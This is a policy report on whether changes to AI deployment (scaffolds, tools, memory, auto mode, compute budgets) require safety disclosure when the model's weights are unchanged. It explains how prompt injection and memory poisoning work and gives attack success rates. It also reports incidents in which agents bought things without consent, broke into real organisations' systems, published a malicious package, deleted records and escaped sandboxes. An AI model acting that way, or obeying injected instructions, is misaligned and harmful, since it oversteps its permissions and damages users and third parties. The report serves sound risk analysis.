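# Which AI deployment features should require safety disclosure when the model is unchanged

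## Models, systems and deployment features

AI companies usually publish an account of the risks when they release a new model. Between releases, they keep changing the products built on that model, for example by connecting it to more software or letting it act with fewer human approvals. These changes can alter what the model does and how much damage a mistake or misuse causes, even when the model itself is unchanged.

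Claude Code, a programming product from Anthropic, is a convenient example. When a program's tests fail, a developer using a plain chat window pastes in the error message, one of Anthropic's Claude models suggests a correction, and the developer decides whether to copy it into the program. *How Claude Code works*, the product's guide, explains that "without tools, Claude can only respond with text." In Claude Code, the developer types "fix the failing tests", and the same model can run the tests, search and edit the files, and run the tests again, using each result in the next step. It can use any command that the developer could type into a terminal, the text window through which programmers operate a computer. Claude Code also loads notes from earlier sessions when a new one starts. In its auto mode, a second AI model reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking a person,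 so the developer can walk away.

The agent and the chat window run on the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the network computes. They differ in the software that runs the loop, the tools, and the permissions that specify which actions need a person's approval. They also differ in their safeguards, which here include the reviewing model and snapshots that let the developer undo file edits, but not actions on remote databases or live services. Finally, they differ in who can use the product and what files and accounts those users bring to it.

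Here, "model" means the trained network, fixed by its weights. "System" means a model together with the software, tools, instructions, permissions and safeguards around it. A deployment feature is a change to the system, or to its conditions of use, that leaves the weights unchanged. The conditions of use include who the users are, so a company that opens a small preview to all its customers has changed them even if it has not edited any code.

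This usage is close to the common one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives GPT-5 as its example of a model and ChatGPT as its example of a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise defines a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as content filters. Laws and industry codes sometimes use "model" more broadly. The distinction would matter less if a model behaved the same way in every system, but according to *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), it is still an open empirical question whether a model's answers in a chat reveal how an agent built on that model will act.

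### What developers add to a model

A **scaffold** is software that calls a model repeatedly, manages the text that the model receives, and passes its outputs to tools or to other model calls. Anthropic calls this a "harness", and its Claude Code glossary states that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." A scaffold can affect which instructions the model receives. For example, when a long session fills the space available for text, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, which can omit instructions that the developer gave early on.

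**Tool access** is a model's permission and means to use other software, such as a browser or an email account. It can directly change test results. In 2025, OpenAI let its earlier model o3 browse the web when comparing it with a new product. o3 did better on factual accuracy than it had in its own safety document, for which OpenAI had tested it without browsing.

**Memory** is information that a system stores in one session and carries into later ones. Claude Code keeps notes on a developer's corrections and preferences and loads up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them each time it starts. Some authors count memory as a tool, but it needs a separate term because it can expose information from one session to an attacker in another.

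An **autonomy mode** is a setting that lets a system take more steps, or riskier ones, without a person approving each. Claude Code has the same tools in manual and auto mode, but in manual mode the developer approves every file edit and shell command, while auto mode hands most of those approvals to the reviewing model.

**Inference compute** is the computation used when a model answers or acts, rather than during training. Claude Code has an "effort level" that controls how much the model reasons before each step. OpenAI sells "Pro" settings of some models that use more computation per answer, and people dispute whether the underlying model's safety tests cover these settings.

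The broadest term is **affordance**, which means something a model's surroundings let it do, through tools, permissions, running time or lack of oversight. A browser logged in to a shop affords buying things, even if nobody meant the model to buy. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a case in which a user asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that worked through a web browser, only to find the cheapest option. Operator made the purchase without the user's permission, although OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent before irreversible actions.

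### Features that arrive with new weights

Auto mode is one of the industry's clearest examples of a deployment feature. Anthropic introduced it as a research preview in the last week of March 2026, and it worked with two existing models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). The reviewing model has its own weights, but it is one of the system's safeguards and does not do the coding. A second change added no new function but gave auto mode to people who had never looked for the setting. From August 14, new sessions on several subscription plans would start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

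Other launches look like new features on an unchanged model but include a new model. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, combined the web research of one earlier product with the browser control of another and added a terminal and access to users' files. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) introduces it as "a new agentic model in the same family as OpenAI o3", and OpenAI had trained it specifically to resist malicious instructions and to ask before consequential actions. The system card, a full safety document, is therefore evidence of what OpenAI does when it releases new weights, but only weak evidence of what it does when it adds a feature to an existing model.

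The same document does point to true features that could come later. OpenAI switched memory off at launch to stop attackers from extracting stored information through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. It also restricted the terminal's network access, and said it might revisit both decisions. Switching memory on for that model would leave the weights unchanged but remove a safeguard that the published risk account relies on.

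A company can release a new model and change a deployment feature on the same day. In its release notes for September 28, 2026, Anthropic listed a new model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and extended auto mode as the starting mode to every plan and provider. Customers who stayed on an older model got only the feature change, while those who moved to Sonnet 5.5 got both and would need a separate test to tell which one caused a later difference in behaviour.

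Even the distinction between changing a model's weights and changing the software around it is partly a convention. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews ways of improving a finished model and groups scaffolds and tools with techniques that involve fine-tuning, a short further round of training. A developer can enable a model to use a web browser either by fine-tuning it, which changes its weights, or by writing a scaffold, which doesn't. The result for users may be much the same, and the fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the original training. A change in the weights is therefore easy to define but a poor measure of how much the risk has changed. This matters for disclosure because developers tend to publish safety documents when they release new models.

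### From model cards to system cards

Such documents at first covered only the model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- to two-page record of its intended uses, its out-of-scope uses, and test results broken down by groups of people and by conditions. The paper's two worked examples were a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments, and its intended readers ranged from software developers to people affected by a model's decisions.

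Meta found the format too narrow for its products. Its *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) pointed out that one image classifier may serve both a system that flags harmful posts and a system that recommends posts, so a card for the classifier describes neither system. Meta's pilot system card covered the ranking of Instagram's feed. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea that risk sits at the boundary of the system. Meta also recognised that system cards go out of date because systems change constantly, and suggested adding a time stamp.

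OpenAI adopted the term "system card" for its image generator DALL·E 2 (the *DALL·E 3 System Card* links to that card) and later appended a much longer one to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). According to a footnote in the GPT-4 card, the analysis often covers the whole system, including use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. The card is nonetheless about a model, and OpenAI published it because it was releasing that model. It explicitly excludes custom fine-tuning and image input. Later cards from several companies are also titled as system cards but timed to the release of new model weights.

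A reader who wants to know what has changed since then has several kinds of document to look at.

| Document | What it usually contains | Whom it reaches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System card | Tests, risks and safeguards of a model or system, normally at launch | Anyone |
| Addendum | An extension of an earlier card to cover a change | Anyone, though it makes little sense without the earlier card |
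| Changelog entry | The fact that a function or setting changed, often in one line | Mostly people who already use the product |
| Report to a regulator | An assessment of risks and safeguards, possibly with confidential detail | Officials |

A company can publish real safety data about a feature without issuing anything called a system card. Anthropic's September entry on auto mode is a single line with no test results, but its August announcement, a product post, included a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers.

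### Frameworks and thresholds

The cards build on frontier safety frameworks, the published rules by which a company assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. These frameworks center on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must apply stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do so but chose, as a precaution, to "treat this launch as High capability" and activated the matching safeguards. This wording refers to the launch rather than the model, and much of the later argument depends on which of the two a threshold applies to. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, recommends what safeguards a deployment needs. The framework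 leaves the company wide discretion, and *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) criticizes it for not ensuring that risks are reduced.

To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, testers try to draw out the most it can do, which is called elicitation. They may give it a scaffold, better prompts or extra training. If they do this well, the result should hold for features the company adds later, and a developer can make the coverage argument, which is that the original assessment already covers those features. OpenAI qualified this argument in the ChatGPT agent card. It said that it had tested with scaffolds, but that its results were a lower bound and that longer runs or different scaffolding could bring out behaviour its testers had not seen.

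### Three separate duties

Debates about features often conflate three duties a company might have. The first is to reassess the risk by checking whether its earlier judgement still holds, and the result can stay in an internal memo. The second is to tell a regulator. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice, for example, send the EU AI Office a risk document called the Model Report. The third is to tell the public. California's SB 53, for example, requires a public transparency report for a new or substantially modified frontier model.

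A company can do any one of these without the others. For example, it can retest a feature, find nothing new and publish nothing, or it can announce a feature to millions of users without retesting anything. There are also decent reasons to tell officials more than the public, though they are not reasons to skip the tests. OpenAI left the details of successful prompt injections out of the ChatGPT agent card to avoid giving attackers a guide, and Meta had warned in 2022 that too much information in a system card could help people manipulate the system.

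An internal safety check can be brief, so a company could run one for many changes. A public document takes longer to prepare and loses readers if it appears every week. A feature may therefore need fresh testing without needing public disclosure, and the paperwork involved in disclosure does not justify skipping the test. But a public account of risk is worth little if nobody has reassessed the risk first.

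The open question is which deployment features should oblige a developer to publish a new or updated account of risk when the weights have not changed. An answer needs a disclosure trigger, meaning an event or a measured change that sets off the obligation, and a standard of materiality, which limits the trigger to changes that could alter a reasonable reader's judgement. Claude Code's release notes for November 9, 2026 list more than twenty changes that such a standard would have to sort. One revised the advice on typefaces for web pages. Another let extensions that the model writes for its own harness switch on without asking the user, in auto mode as well as in the mode that skips permission checks.

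## How scaffolds, computation and tools raise capability without retraining

Given the same text, a model with fixed weights computes the same probabilities for the next token, which is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Deployment features leave the weights unchanged but alter what text the model receives, how many times it runs and which of its outputs are used. This can make a system far more capable, though how much depends heavily on the task and on what the system could already do.

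### What each addition does

Scaffolds help largely by catching errors before they spread. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. Without any checks, it gets all ten right in about 35% of runs (0.9¹⁰). Now suppose a scaffold splits the task up, tests the result of each step, and gives the model one more try when a step fails. If the test is reliable and the second try is as good as the first, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole task about 90% of the time, even though the model's accuracy on each attempt is still 90%.

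Scaffolds vary in complexity, as shown by two in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents on long tasks. In ReAct, the agent takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before every action, several more propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated one.

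A system can use extra inference compute serially, on one long attempt that leaves room to notice mistakes and start again, or in parallel, on several separate attempts from which it picks one. The choice can be made by a program, for instance one that runs each candidate piece of code against a set of tests, by another call to a model, or by a vote among the answers.

Tools supply things that more thinking can't reliably provide. A search engine finds facts that the training data lacked, and a calculator gets the arithmetic right every time. A model that can run its own code can check whether the code works. Some tools let the model act, for example by sending an email or editing a file on a company's server. These are new kinds of tasks, and benchmarks may miss them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, guidance from an industry group of AI developers, recommends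 considering a separate assessment for new abilities such as computer use, even if the model looks weaker on traditional tests.

### Ten attempts at one problem

The gain from parallel attempts is the easiest to calculate. If a model solves a problem on 20% of attempts, ten independent attempts all fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so at least one succeeds about 89% of the time. If the system can recognise a successful attempt, its success rate is also about 89%.

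In practice the attempts are rarely independent, because they come from the same weights and tend to fail on the same problems. A 20% average can mean that the model always solves one problem in five and never solves the rest, so ten attempts solve no more problems than one. The average is also 20% if the model solves half of the problems 40% of the time and never solves the other half. Ten attempts then raise the share of problems solved at least once to only about 50%.

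Weak checking also reduces the gain. Suppose the attempts are independent, but the checker passes every right answer and also one in ten wrong answers. If the system submits the first answer that passes, it is right about 69% of the time. If it cannot tell right answers from wrong ones and picks at random, its accuracy falls back to 20%. A majority vote can do better than a random pick, but only when the right answer is more common than any single wrong answer.

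McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI a fixed budget of tokens per problem and compared using it all on one attempt with splitting it among ten. They counted a problem as solved if any of the ten attempts was right, which amounts to perfect checking. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, splitting the budget raised the models' average score from 42% to 61%. If each attempt had an independent 42% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed more than 99% of the time. Part of the shortfall is because each short attempt had only a tenth of the tokens, but another part probably comes from questions that the models get wrong however often they try.

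Splitting the budget helped much less on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real software engineering problems, where the average rose from 67% to 70%. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, the three newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, though the researchers used only twelve problems.

The same researchers also let the models submit answers repeatedly within one attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised scores by 25 percentage points when the models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they weren't. Even the 9-point gain overstates what a product would achieve, because the researchers gave credit if any submission was right, whereas a product usually has to give one answer. When they scored only the first or last submission, results fell on most of the benchmarks, and fell furthest on HealthBench, a medical test on which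 models would reach a good answer and then move away from it.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Benchmarks use different scales, so it is hard to say whether a search tool improves a model more than a better prompt does. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the **compute-equivalent gain**. To calculate it, researchers measure how well a model trained with computation C performs with an enhancement, such as a tool. They then estimate C′, the training computation a model would need to perform equally well without the enhancement. The gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement improved performance on that benchmark as much as using five times the training computation would have.

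One example in the survey was Toolformer, a small language model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training computation. Toolformer's gain on those benchmarks was therefore more than 20, meaning that tool use improved its performance as much as increasing its training computation more than 20-fold would have. Most of the enhancements in the survey had gains above 5.

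Toolformer's fine-tuning changed its weights, though, as did several other techniques in the survey. The techniques that needed no training give clearer evidence of what is possible with fixed weights. Asking a model to reason step by step improved results on many benchmarks by as much as using more than 9 times the training computation would have. Showing it a few solved examples was equivalent to more than 26 times the training computation on one test of language understanding. LATS, a scaffold in which a model gives sub-tasks to copies of itself and learns from failed attempts, was equivalent to more than 10 times on a programming test. It also used about 80 times as much computation per answer, so the developer spends some of the computation saved in training on running the model.

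These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since they describe models from 2023 and earlier. Davidson and his co-authors took them from other people's papers rather than running experiments, and they did not have high confidence in any single estimate. The unit can also mislead readers who forget that each figure applies only to a particular benchmark. A calculator might raise a model's arithmetic score as much as twenty times the training computation would, but the extra training would also improve the model at nearly everything else.

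### Changing only the scaffold

More recent studies use current models and try to vary one thing at a time. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. The scaffolds were ReAct, one that made the model write a full plan before carrying it out, and one that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater.

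On the harder questions, the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 6 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 28 for Claude Opus 4.7. The Opus figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and it drops to 14 if those runs count as failures. Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models in the study, gained the most from the structured scaffolds on the harder questions, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. The tools may account for some of the gap, because ReAct kept the web browser from its standard version, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor.

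METR got a very different result on its own tasks, many of which involve software. It measures a model's time horizon, roughly the human working time of tasks that the model completes half the time. Many people had suspected that METR's figures were too low because it used plain general-purpose scaffolds instead of the products AI companies had tuned for their own models. So METR compared two of those products with its plain scaffolds, running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's coding product, Codex, and Triframe. It then resampled the results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which favors neither scaffold. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe, but the difference is not statistically significant.

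METR quadrupled Claude Code's token budget to check whether it had run out of tokens, but the result barely changed. METR suggested that the products may have done no better because people mostly use them interactively, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished a run by offering to save its changes, although there was no user to respond.

METR found that specialised engineering added little to simpler scaffolds, which already gave the models tools, a loop, and 8 or 16 million tokens to work with. A product launch can involve moving a model from a chat window to its first scaffold, which gives it tools and a loop for the first time, and METR's comparison doesn't cover that step.

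The result also does not carry over to every kind of task. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which lists the accuracy and cost of 18 models in various scaffolds. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research. In the most extreme cases, a change of scaffold achieved the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. On GAIA, however, the same change of scaffold improved some models and made others worse, and on several benchmarks it substantially changed the ranking of models.

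The leaderboard is not a controlled experiment. Most of its specialised scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so their designers may have tailored them to it, and Gundlach and colleagues mostly compared them with a single general-purpose scaffold. Still, the mixed results on GAIA suggest that scaffolds do not raise scores by a fixed amount. A developer that wants to know how a new scaffold affects a particular model will have to test the two together.

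There are fewer good measurements of the effect of tools alone. None of these three comparisons isolates it, and the leaderboard counts tools as part of the scaffold. OpenAI came closer when it found that o3 was more accurate with browsing than without it, but that result covers only one tool and one kind of question.

### More computation for the same model

In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues kept the model and scaffold fixed and raised the number of tokens each attempt could use. The scaffold summarised long runs, much as Claude Code does. The table shows the average gain from increasing the token budget from the level evaluators usually allow to the larger one.

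| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are a poor measure of how much computation helps with programming, because the researchers started measuring at the top of the usual range. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an article about the same research, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two benchmarks by about 25%. A company that tested a model at 1 million tokens and later sold a mode that runs to 10 million would therefore be selling a noticeably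 more capable system than the one it had tested.

On HealthBench, by contrast, increasing the computation budget more than 600-fold barely changed performance, at least with this scaffold. AISI suggests that computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and does little where feedback is weak or absent. This is consistent with the earlier calculation for ten attempts.

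Hacking tasks have this kind of feedback, and the gains are large. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the time horizon on AISI's cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. The horizon here is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The longest tasks benefit most because the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, so a tight budget cuts them off first. AISI's simulated network attack "The Last Ones" would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it on a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

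Such budgets are not expensive. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study by AISI and the security company Irregular, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An ordinary customer could afford such runs if the product allowed them, so a cap on running time or tokens does restrict what the system can do.

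The gains slowed as the budget grew, because each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Newer models made better use of long runs than older ones in the same type of scaffold, which suggests that part of the ability comes from the model. AISI could not say precisely how much the scaffold contributed.

### Deep Think and the problem of new training

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think looks like a perfect example of extra computation on an existing model. It considers several lines of reasoning in parallel, and its name suggests a setting of Gemini 2.5 rather than a new model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) gives these scores for it beside those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no tools for either:

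| Benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Deep Think |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 21.6% | 34.8% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 31.6% | 60.7% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 74.2% | 87.6% |

The Olympiad row probably understates the difference, because Deep Think had a single attempt, while the comparison scores that Google DeepMind took from the website MathArena were the best of 32.

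But Google had also "additionally trained" Deep Think with new reinforcement learning techniques, which reward a model for successful reasoning, and had given it access to a curated collection of solutions to mathematics problems. The weights were therefore new, so readers can't tell how much of the 13-point gap on Humanity's Last Exam comes from parallel computation and how much from training. To separate the two, they would need Google to publish a score for the 2.5 Pro weights with the same parallel method.

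The gap also varied. On five tasks from RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research, Google DeepMind found that Deep Think performed broadly like 2.5 Pro, better on some and worse on others.

### An outside company's research system

A developer's own comparisons cover only the systems it builds or tests, but other companies also put its models into their own scaffolds. For example, in November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. The result means that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) credits a research system that the company developed, which ran instances of a non-public Anthropic model on PSI's infrastructure.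 The system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it.

This kind of mathematics suits a scaffold well. The system could work for days, and repeated attempts are useful because Lean can reliably check them. But these advantages don't establish that PSI's software enabled the model to prove a conjecture it couldn't have proved alone.

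One successful run can't support that conclusion, because the model might have found the proof in a much simpler scaffold. Testing this would require running the same model in something like ReAct, with the same time and computation, preferably more than once. Running PSI's system with an older model would also help, since a success would suggest that the software made the difference. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he didn't know what role the harness had played compared with the model.

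Aaronson was also surprised that the conjecture was not in a large batch of solved problems that OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier, and he assumed OpenAI had tried it. Even if OpenAI had tried and failed, it would have used a different model as well as different software, so its failure would not show what PSI's scaffold had added.

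## How access, memory and autonomy create new ways to cause harm

A system can become more dangerous without becoming better at any task. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day across all its users and makes a damaging mistake in one of every 1,000, or ten a day. If the people who approve its actions catch nine of those mistakes, one gets through. Without approvals, all ten do. The damage also grows if someone moves the agent from a test copy of a database to the live one. In both cases, the model's benchmark scores would stay the same.

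Deployment features can expose the model to text from strangers, give it access to accounts and systems it can damage, carry material from one session into the next, and reduce the number of actions a person checks. Running several agents together can also cause failures that rarely occur with a single agent.

### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

A language model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and it can process part of the page as an instruction. Prompt injection exploits this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text instructing the reader to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. If a user asks an agent to summarise the inbox and the attack works, the agent also forwards the messages. The attacker can send the same email to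 a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. The hidden text might also work on a chatbot, but without tools the chatbot could at worst produce a bad summary.

How often such attacks succeed depends heavily on where the model is working. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, in which all 200 attempts failed in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A company that tested only the coding environment would have seen no successful attacks, even though a persistent attacker could usually break the same model once it controlled a desktop.

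Anthropic's September 2026 figures for Fable 5.1 are much lower for browsers and desktops. The added safeguards are probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The browser test also included auto mode's reviewing model.

| Where the agent worked | Successful attempts without added safeguards | With them | Scenarios broken at least once, without and with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
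| Web browser | 2.64% | 0% | 10 and 0 of 110 |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 and 2 of 14 |
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 and 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 and 36 of 40 |

The attacks differed between rows, so the table doesn't rank the settings by danger. The browser test used ten attempts per scenario, with attacks that testers had devised against an older model. The other rows come from Shade, an automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan. It had 200 attempts per scenario and had practised on the same scenarios, an advantage that real attackers rarely have. Still, the success rate per attempt is not enough to judge the risk. In the last row, with probes on, about seven in eight attempts failed, but Shade eventually got through in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

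The zero for browsers is encouraging but does not prove immunity. Even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.7% at the 95% confidence level. A low average can also hide a single attack that works nearly every time. All copies of an agent share the same weights, so an attack that works on one copy will often work on the others. The Decoder reported an earlier zero, for Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, and noted that OpenAI had acknowledged the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

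In the coding tests, a safeguard against one kind of misuse exposed users to a different attack by passing their requests to a less robust model. Fable 5.1 has a classifier that looks for dangerous cybersecurity requests, and when it flags one, the product sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests it handled and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. Against the stronger attacker, Fable 5.1 again had no failures in 2,826 requests.

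That comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because Gray Swan had trained the attacker against earlier Claude models. On a separate benchmark of 1,804 attacks from public competitions, the success rate was about the same whichever model answered. The comparison still shows that safeguards can interfere with each other, which testing each component alone would miss.

Improving the safeguards around a fixed model can also reduce risk. In Anthropic's earlier browser tests, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with no safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones. Turning off the improved safeguards would have raised the rate more than fivefold without any change to the model's weights.

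OpenAI's 2025 tests of ChatGPT agent covered only the model, without the monitors and filters around it. The model resisted 67% of attacks that required it to fetch sensitive information for the attacker, compared with 75% for the o3 version of Operator. OpenAI warned that a prompt injection could do more damage than in earlier launches because the agent had more tools available at once.

### Accounts and live systems within reach

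An agent with access to real accounts can cause harm by mistake, without any attacker. OpenAI's examples for ChatGPT agent were buying the wrong product and typing a user's private information into an online form. The severity of a mistake depends on what the account allows the agent to do. An agent that can only read a shared folder may leak files, while one that can also edit the folder may delete them.

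*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models had more access than Anthropic intended and each gained unauthorised entry to real organisations' systems. The incidents took place during cybersecurity tests, built by an outside partner, in which the models had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected.

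In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to reach a real security vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts and stopped once it concluded that they were real. In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task.

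Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned. The connection turned an otherwise harmless exercise into an attack on other people's systems without giving the models any new skill.

Access was only part of the cause. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly wrote that they were in a simulation. By September, it had also judged the models' conduct misaligned. It identified "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, meaning that they were willing to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

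Some of the evidence came from editing what the models saw in the original transcripts and rerunning them from those points. When it was clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions did not meaningfully change, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to proceed when it saw hints that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model's original decision to stop may have been luck, because it carried on in most reruns.

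Anthropic also ran several models in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These later models took harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true, so it is hard to know how they would behave on the real internet. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, and *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that it was less likely to leave its test environment in controlled tests.

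A separate incident shows that fixing the misconfiguration would not have fully solved the problem. When the UK's AISI tested Mythos 5 on a similar exercise, AISI deliberately turned on internet access, as was then its standard practice. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Models can also sometimes create their own access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions OpenAI's disclosure that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

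These incidents don't show how often ordinary products would behave this way, because the models had been instructed to carry out a cyberattack and the testers had turned off the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as severe. But it admitted that its pre-release audits had given it no warning of misalignment this serious. In the September system card, it raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

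### What memory carries into later sessions

Memory allows a mistaken note to affect every later session that loads it, whereas closing a session without memory usually limits a misunderstanding to the work already done. For example, a coding agent might record that a folder contains only temporary files, then delete something important from it a month later. The user may have corrected the agent's answer at the time without realising that the note was still there.

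Small error rates can add up when a model keeps memory between sessions. If each session has a 0.5% chance of leaving a harmful note in memory and nobody removes any, the chance that at least one is present after 200 sessions is about 63% (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). A test that starts each session with an empty memory would not detect this buildup.

Memory can also create a risk across two sessions that would each be fairly safe alone. Suppose an agent reads a malicious web page on Monday, when it has no access to payments, and stores a false note about where to send invoice payments. On Thursday, it has access to payments, and the same user asks it to pay a supplier. The attacker's instruction now comes from the agent's own notes, so a safeguard that checks only new web content could miss it.

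An agent with memory can also leak private information to the websites it visits. An agent that remembers a user's medical appointment may have no reason to mention it while booking a hotel, but an attacker could hide an instruction on the hotel's website telling the agent to disclose it. OpenAI disabled memory in ChatGPT agent, which is good evidence that the company considered this attack plausible but doesn't show how often it would have worked.

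Researchers know less about these failures than about injections within one session. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) found little existing evidence about what goes wrong when agents run continuously, deal with real people and can modify their own stored state. They tested such agents in a live laboratory over several weeks, and saw them comply with people who had no authority over them and take destructive actions on the systems they ran on. Memory was only one of several differences between those agents and a chatbot, so the study can't show how much memory contributed to these failures.

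### Fewer chances to catch a mistake

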